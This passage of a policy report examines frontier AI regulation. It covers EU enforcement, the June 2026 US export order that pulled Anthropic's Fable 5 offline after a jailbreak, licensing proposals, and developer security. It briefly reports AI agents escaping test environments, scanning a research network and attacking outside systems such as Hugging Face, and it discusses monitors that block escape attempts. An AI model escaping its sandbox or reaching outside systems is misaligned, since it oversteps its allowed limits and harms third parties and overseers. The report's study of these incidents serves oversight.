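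|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | A model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| Duty to reduce risk | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| Official tests of models | Yes | No |
| Removal from the market | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine on a developer with €40 billion in turnover | €1.2 billion | $1 million per violation |

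These are maximums, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the seriousness and length of the breach. It has been willing to fine large American companies under other laws. According to etailment, in July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but the press had reported them by 26 August.

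The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It did not send these requests to some providers with which it had already been in close contact. In a second set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

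These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. Euractiv reports that a company that does not answer one can expect a second, and then a fine if it ignores that too.

In October the Commission turned to the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the Commission found these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in an interview for dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that both companies and several Chinese ones had received binding requests.

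On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

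In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not found any provider in breach of these rules or fined one.

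The Commission has acted more slowly than California, whose attorney general sued OpenAI in November even though the state's frontier AI statute is much weaker than the EU's rules. Some of the delay is procedural, because the Commission starts by asking questions. But four months after it learned of the Hugging Face breach, it was still asking how many incidents there had been.

### Models that never reach the market

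The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on the open internet, so the exception for real-world tests may not help the Commission.

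A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* takes a different view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading would let the Commission act after an escape but would do little to prevent one, because a duty to isolate a test is useful only if it applies before the test starts. The Act's reach would also depend on where the victim is. If an agent escaped and attacked only the Australian Medicare portal, the Act might not apply.

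Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents were a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was offering it in the EU when the tests ran, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. But most of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased prototype, and a breach by the prototype alone would be harder to bring under the Act.

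The Act may also cover models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume otherwise. The Act's introductory recitals exclude models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act might therefore cover an unreleased model that runs part of a developer's customer service but not one that only helps researchers design its successor, although that use may be among the most dangerous. No court has yet decided how far the exclusion extends, and OpenAI or Anthropic could ask one to do so if the Commission fines them.

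If the duties depended on the company rather than the model, it would not matter whether a particular model is on the market, but legislators would still have to remove the research exemption before the duties could cover internal tests.

### Checking what providers report

According to Agence Europe, the AI Office had 140 staff before its powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the office has since added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 work on safety, fewer than 80 people supervise all providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI had to review billions of its own test and training runs to find the Medicare breach.

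In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that providers had reported incidents, but acknowledged that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. That last problem depends on how well developers monitor their own tests, so more staff in Brussels would not fix it.

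The Commission is trying to depend less on what providers tell it. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and states on its AI Act help site that it has sought outside contractors to help evaluate AI agents. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the EU still lacks this capacity and that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and training compute, the figure that triggers those duties.

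Testing models would not reveal every failure. The AI Office could have evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol thoroughly in June without learning that OpenAI's package server had a route to the internet, or that staff had seen agents using it. Regulators are more likely to find such facts in internal documents and interviews with employees, and Financial Express reports that they can ask for both. But they first need a reason to ask, which might come from a report through the Commission's new Whistleblower Tool, where people who work with a provider can securely report violations.

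### Industry's objections and the Commission's answers

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and that companies can comply with the Act in other ways. Kaplan's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit, because the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems to cover incidents outside the Act's definition. Judging by the incidents of 2026, that part of the Code is also one of the most useful.

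Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but warned that the rules could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. The Commission asks providers to submit documents through EU SEND, a platform it says keeps them confidential. That does more to address Google's concern about trade secrets than its concern about slower AI development.

Also in July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained little from the campaign.

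Virkkunen rejects the claim that the Act is already out of date. She says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and the Scientific Panel can advise on new developments, according to Arab48. The official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing seems to take a narrower view of their scope. Virkkunen also told dpa that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough, and that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous.

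President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The requests to Chinese developers are some evidence against this, as is the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents themselves. But formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, according to Bloomberg, and the Commission may weigh that when deciding whether to open them.

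## Government control of releases: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used export rules written for other purposes to force two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. The European Commission has the power to order an AI model off the market but has not yet done so.

### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report.

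At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

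On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. He reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

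Under those commitments, Anthropic will give officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell the government about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### Two accounts of the weakness

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former AI czar. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

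Anthropic replied on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if regulators applied this standard across the industry.

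On 30 June Anthropic gave a later account that was slightly less favourable to itself, acknowledging that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from getting this help. The government may still have worried that the same technique would unlock more dangerous abilities, though Anthropic denies that it would. Sacks claims that Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model before the order, but Anthropic's two statements do not mention such a request.

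Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so a malicious complaint from it is unlikely. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such assessments happen at CAISI, the federal testing body. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still have one serious gap. Outsiders would need to see the Amazon report and the government's evaluation to judge whether these safeguards had one.

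### Is access to a model an export?

The June letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

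Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner.

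The larger doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving the model weights to a French engineer in California would probably be a release of technology. But a French customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code.

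The Commerce Department's past opinions favour Anthropic. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

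The government could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version of ordinary software with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

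Alternatively, as Rozenshtein suggests, a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled cyberweapon. He wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter restricts the models by name and doesn't mention particular answers, so his theory is harder to apply to this order, though a future order could use it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably leaves the legal question open.

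### No review and no published criteria

Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Kessler told the July hearing that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

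Nobody outside the government knew what result would lead the department to send another developer a similar letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the department to publish the threat it was addressing and the steps that would end the restriction. The lack of criteria also made it hard to dismiss the suspicion that the administration had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Neither fact proves a political motive, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks.

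No agreed technical standard existed either. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A government could adopt such a scale, but it would want someone other than the developer to score jailbreaks.

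Kessler was in no hurry to write rules and told the hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools" available if they do not follow the June executive order. The order's framework is voluntary, but a developer that declines to take part now has to consider that the government may act against it as it did against Anthropic.

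### What the order could do that disclosure laws cannot

The order was model-based regulation in its narrowest form, because it applied to two models by name. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. It set no rules for how Anthropic should run tests, guard its weights or supervise agents inside the company. However, Sacks's complaint was largely about the company's conduct, and Anthropic promised changes in its conduct as it regained permission to sell its models. The government used its control over two products to influence a developer's conduct, though no statute specified what that conduct should be.

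California could not have done this under SB 53, which provides for fines but does not let the state take Fable 5 away from customers. If a released model really were helping people attack hospitals, the power to stop it the same evening would be far more useful than a report or a fine.

The speed also had drawbacks. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a restriction on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Such an order would also do little to stop the use of an open-weight model.

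### Options for a statute

Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. The proposals differ mainly in who can block a release.

**Notice to government** is the lightest option. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Before deploying one, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing and data it had used in training, what tests it had run and what risks it knew of. The developer would not have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, as employers do for hiring people without permission to work. The government could therefore halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

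Under this plan, the developer decides when to release, based on its own evidence and without waiting for approval. The power to suspend a registration is much stronger than the rest of the scheme. Unless the statute specified who could use that power, on what grounds, and how the developer could appeal, a suspension could look much like the June order.

OpenAI proposed **mandatory testing without a veto** in a blueprint for federal law on 2 June. CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release but could not block it, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the risks it would test for, including loss of control.

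Even so, the test would give officials evidence they could use under other laws, and it would be harder to abuse than a veto. Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. The agency has more hacking expertise than most but works largely in secret. The FRONTIER Act relies more on developers' plans, incident reports and independent review than on a decision about each model.

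**A licence or veto.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring a qualified third party to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei published the proposal on 10 June, two days before the government blocked Anthropic's models.

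Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his plan as a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It suggests that an agency could step in only for listed reasons: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. A strict licence, by contrast, would keep a model off the market until an official approved it. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency might have to ask a court to impose any penalty or ban, with temporary orders allowed if catastrophe were imminent, and the developer could seek expedited judicial review.

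The Commerce Department probably could not have acted on Amazon's report under those rules. Amazon would not have qualified as an independent evaluator, because Anthropic's plan excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer. This exclusion would have protected Anthropic from a hasty order, but it could also delay a response when someone with a financial interest discovers a real danger.

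In an emergency, ARI's blueprint would let senior officials named in the statute halt a model at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the order against Anthropic, which lasted until 30 June, would have ended on the evening of Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court.

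**An industry body under supervision.** On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deception abilities. Formal rules would follow once the tests proved reliable. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. It could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

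Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the proposal, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that within days the White House was reviewing a plan on the same model, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A voluntary body could start work without waiting for Congress, but it would have little power over a developer that disliked its findings, at least until the formal rules arrived.

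| Option | Who decides on release | Evidence | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Commerce Department | Its own unpublished evaluation | Immediate; in force for 18 days | Ordinary lawsuit |
| Register (Hadfield) | Developer, unless the government suspends registration | Developer's disclosures | No wait for approval; suspension could be rapid | For the statute to specify |
| Test without a veto (OpenAI) | Developer | CAISI's tests | Release possible once CAISI's deadline passes | Little to appeal, as CAISI cannot block |
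| Veto on listed grounds (Anthropic) | An agency, possibly only through a court | Developer's reports and an independent evaluation | Temporary orders if catastrophe is imminent | Expedited judicial review |
| Emergency order (ARI) | Named senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of severe harm, for an extension | Immediate; lapses after 72 hours without a court petition | Normal appeals after a court ruling |
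| Industry body (Hassabis) | Developer at first; the body may gain power later | The body's own tests | Up to 30 days before release | In finance, to the SEC and then the courts |

By mid-July, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had moved closer together. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single American-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Altman's position went further than the blueprint OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. The three still disagreed about how much say the government should have in the final decision.

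The Fable 5 case suggests that none of these bodies should rely only on testing before release. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Yet the government learned of Amazon's finding within three days of release. A statute therefore also needs a process for handling problems that appear after release, one that lets officials act quickly on a serious finding and lets a developer quickly challenge a weak one.

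### Whether the plans favour incumbents

When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Economists use the term regulatory capture for the broader danger that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

Anthropic's proposed threshold would exempt most small companies. The rules would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Among the hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch would be covered, Dogwood would be exempt, and Cedar would be exempt while its revenue stays modest. An Anthropic representative told WIRED that it is hard to imagine a start-up reaching the revenue figure. But WIRED points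 out that competitive frontier models now cost billions of dollars to develop, so a handful of promising start-ups might cross the thresholds.

The delay would probably matter more to those start-ups than the fees. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits a month for a test, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Khan calls OpenAI's required audits and tests a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier, and notes that OpenAI does not say where the frontier begins or who pays.

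The companies' influence over the tests is a greater danger than the thresholds. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its testing methods with the companies it will test. Those companies have much of the expertise, so excluding them would make the tests worse, but they could also steer the methods towards dangers they already handle well. Khan recommends that the government consult the public and give reasons before it changes a binding standard. The body Hassabis proposes would be even more exposed to the companies' influence, because they would fund it.

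ARI would let developers contribute evidence but have the government set the standards. Anthropic proposes pooling funding for evaluators and having officials randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to propose giving up the choice of its own evaluator.

OpenAI's blueprint is more open to the charge on state law. It asks Congress to adopt the main ideas of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that the override could take effect years before CAISI has working tests, leaving developers with weaker duties than they have now. Anthropic says Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

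### Harm before release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The next day, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after agents had scanned the company's research network. Officials were helping to decide who could use OpenAI's models, but they had no similar say over the test. A release review might never have examined the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

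The same gap appears in several proposals. Anthropic would require risk reports to cover models used only inside a company if they are substantially riskier than those it sells. But its definition of a reportable loss of control, written before the Hugging Face breach, covers only incidents that cause death or injury, as SB 53's does. Hadfield leaves open whether registration should extend to purely internal use.

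In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu cited the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to argue for his AI Kill Switch Act. But the bill excludes structured testing, so it probably would not cover those incidents. Congress could remove that exclusion and keep the shutdown power.

ARI's blueprint would extend government oversight further into the company's internal work. It would count a developer's own use of a model as deployment, have government examiners inspect safety practices, and let officials halt development as well as release. The examiners may matter more than the power to halt, because officials can stop a dangerous test only if they know about it.

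## Security requirements for developers

In April 2026, a small group of people used a contractor's access to run one of Anthropic's most restricted models for about two weeks without permission. Nobody has reported that they copied its weights, so a law that only required developers to guard their weights would not have covered the case. Security rules for frontier developers have to deal with outsiders who steal weights or other secrets, employees and contractors who misuse their access, and models that reach outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July.

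### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

Anthropic had given only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could improve their defences before a wider release. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced this plan and had used it regularly since. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

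Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how a group gained access. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic used for other models, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had revealed. Bloomberg's unnamed source said that the group used the model to build simple websites and made no hacking requests, to avoid detection, and claimed that it also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

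Anthropic said in April that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment. Its August 2026 risk report probably describes the same case. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises it, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data. The month, the model and the two weeks fit Bloomberg's story, but Bloomberg's source described a guessed location and did not mention an exploited flaw, so these could be two incidents.

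*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen once thousands of people at 40 companies had access. His worry is reasonable, but this group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, which is a guess. Even if Chinese users did get in the same way, they would have lost access to the model when Anthropic closed that route, whereas a thief who had the weights could have kept it.

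From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

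It is harder to establish what Anthropic changed because of the Mythos case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. But the effort began in early April, before Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic attributes it to the growth of its internal agents and to Mythos's value as a target. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use on sensitive clusters.

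### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. It defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
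| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in operations they give top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold or a hundredfold with each step. RAND expected protection against the most capable attackers to require significantly more investment over several years.

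Most developers have published the security level they aim for. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale directly and recommends about level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

Anthropic uses its own scale. It activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The ASL-3 security standard aims to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Earlier that month, Anthropic had widened the standard's exclusions from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. ASL-3 is therefore somewhat weaker than RAND's third level, which covers insiders. The exclusion does not excuse the Mythos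 case, because a contractor who guesses a web location is hardly a sophisticated insider.

By August 2026 Anthropic was describing a different threat, writing that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences in the spring. Outsiders cannot tell from either company's statements which RAND level an independent examiner has confirmed.

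RAND's scale also covers only the protection of model weights. A developer could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence agency and still give 50,000 poorly vetted people access to an unfiltered model, or test a model's hacking ability on a machine with an open internet connection.

### What Europe and California already require

The EU AI Act requires developers to protect models with systemic risk. This duty may cover cases like Mythos, because an introductory recital mentions unauthorised access and accidental leaks as well as theft.

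The Code of Practice requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them, and preventing a model from copying its own weights to outside systems. A signatory may choose different measures if they achieve the same objectives. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

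California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights, but each developer chooses the level of protection. The Mythos users apparently neither altered nor transferred the weights, so this part of the framework would not cover their access.

The Code and SB 53 differ most in what developers must report after a theft. The Code treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. SB 53 makes access to weights reportable only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government copied a Californian developer's best model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state.

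Neither law is clear about whether it covers tests of unreleased models. The European Commission and outside lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for both laws, covers models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI could plausibly read that as including or excluding a hacking test with an unreleased prototype.

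American federal requirements have so far come through contracts and promises. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys. These would bind developers only as a condition of its contracts. Signatories of the White House accord are due to have minimum standards for their own controls by 31 January 2027. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promises that OpenAI will work with Congress on mandatory, "capability-based" safety rules. For security, that could mean a scale like Google's, with stronger protection for more dangerous models.

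ARI proposes binding federal standards for companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million in the past year on training. Each company would publish a framework that meets the standards and name an officer responsible for it, and the government could penalise companies that did not comply. Regulators could not lower the level of safety from one review to the next. The plan's five risk areas include hacking by models and loss of control, but not the theft of model weights, so regulators would have to add it.

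### Responsibility for tests and contractors

Anthropic concedes that its spring security effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly, and it reviewed most evaluations afterwards by sampling transcripts. After the summer's incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

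Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept a set of practices. The tester should seal the environment by default, verify this before each evaluation, and make sure the tasks are solvable. It should also tell the model what is out of bounds and watch the test in real time. These practices correspond closely to the summer's failures, such as Irregular's open connections, OpenAI's impossible tasks and AISI's lack of real-time monitoring. In September Anthropic called the practices requirements that partners "must meet". At the end of August it was still preparing similar ones for the partners who use Mythos 5 without hacking safeguards.

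OpenAI made comparable changes after July, tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Contracts can partly secure outside testing, because a developer can refuse to supply a model to a careless tester. But the developer may be reluctant to enforce the contract if it needs the test results before a release, and the companies that models attack are not parties to the contract. A statute could make the developer responsible for the safety of every test of its unreleased models, even when another company runs the test. If Irregular misconfigured a test for Meta, Meta could still recover money from Irregular, but it would remain responsible to the regulator.

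The same principle would fit the Mythos case. A developer that lets an outside firm's workers use a restricted model could be responsible for checking how the firm vets them, limiting what each worker can access and keeping records of use. A rule that applied only to outside firms would be less effective, because many are small and only the developer can see all the access it has granted.

### Four kinds of legal duty

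The lightest duty is to disclose security practices. It costs little, and the Anthropic risk report shows that disclosure can reveal serious failures. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report for revealing alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish. But a company might write less candidly if each admission could lead to a fine. Publishing a detailed account of a company's defences also helps attackers. SB 53 therefore lets developers remove such details, which may leave readers with only general assurances.

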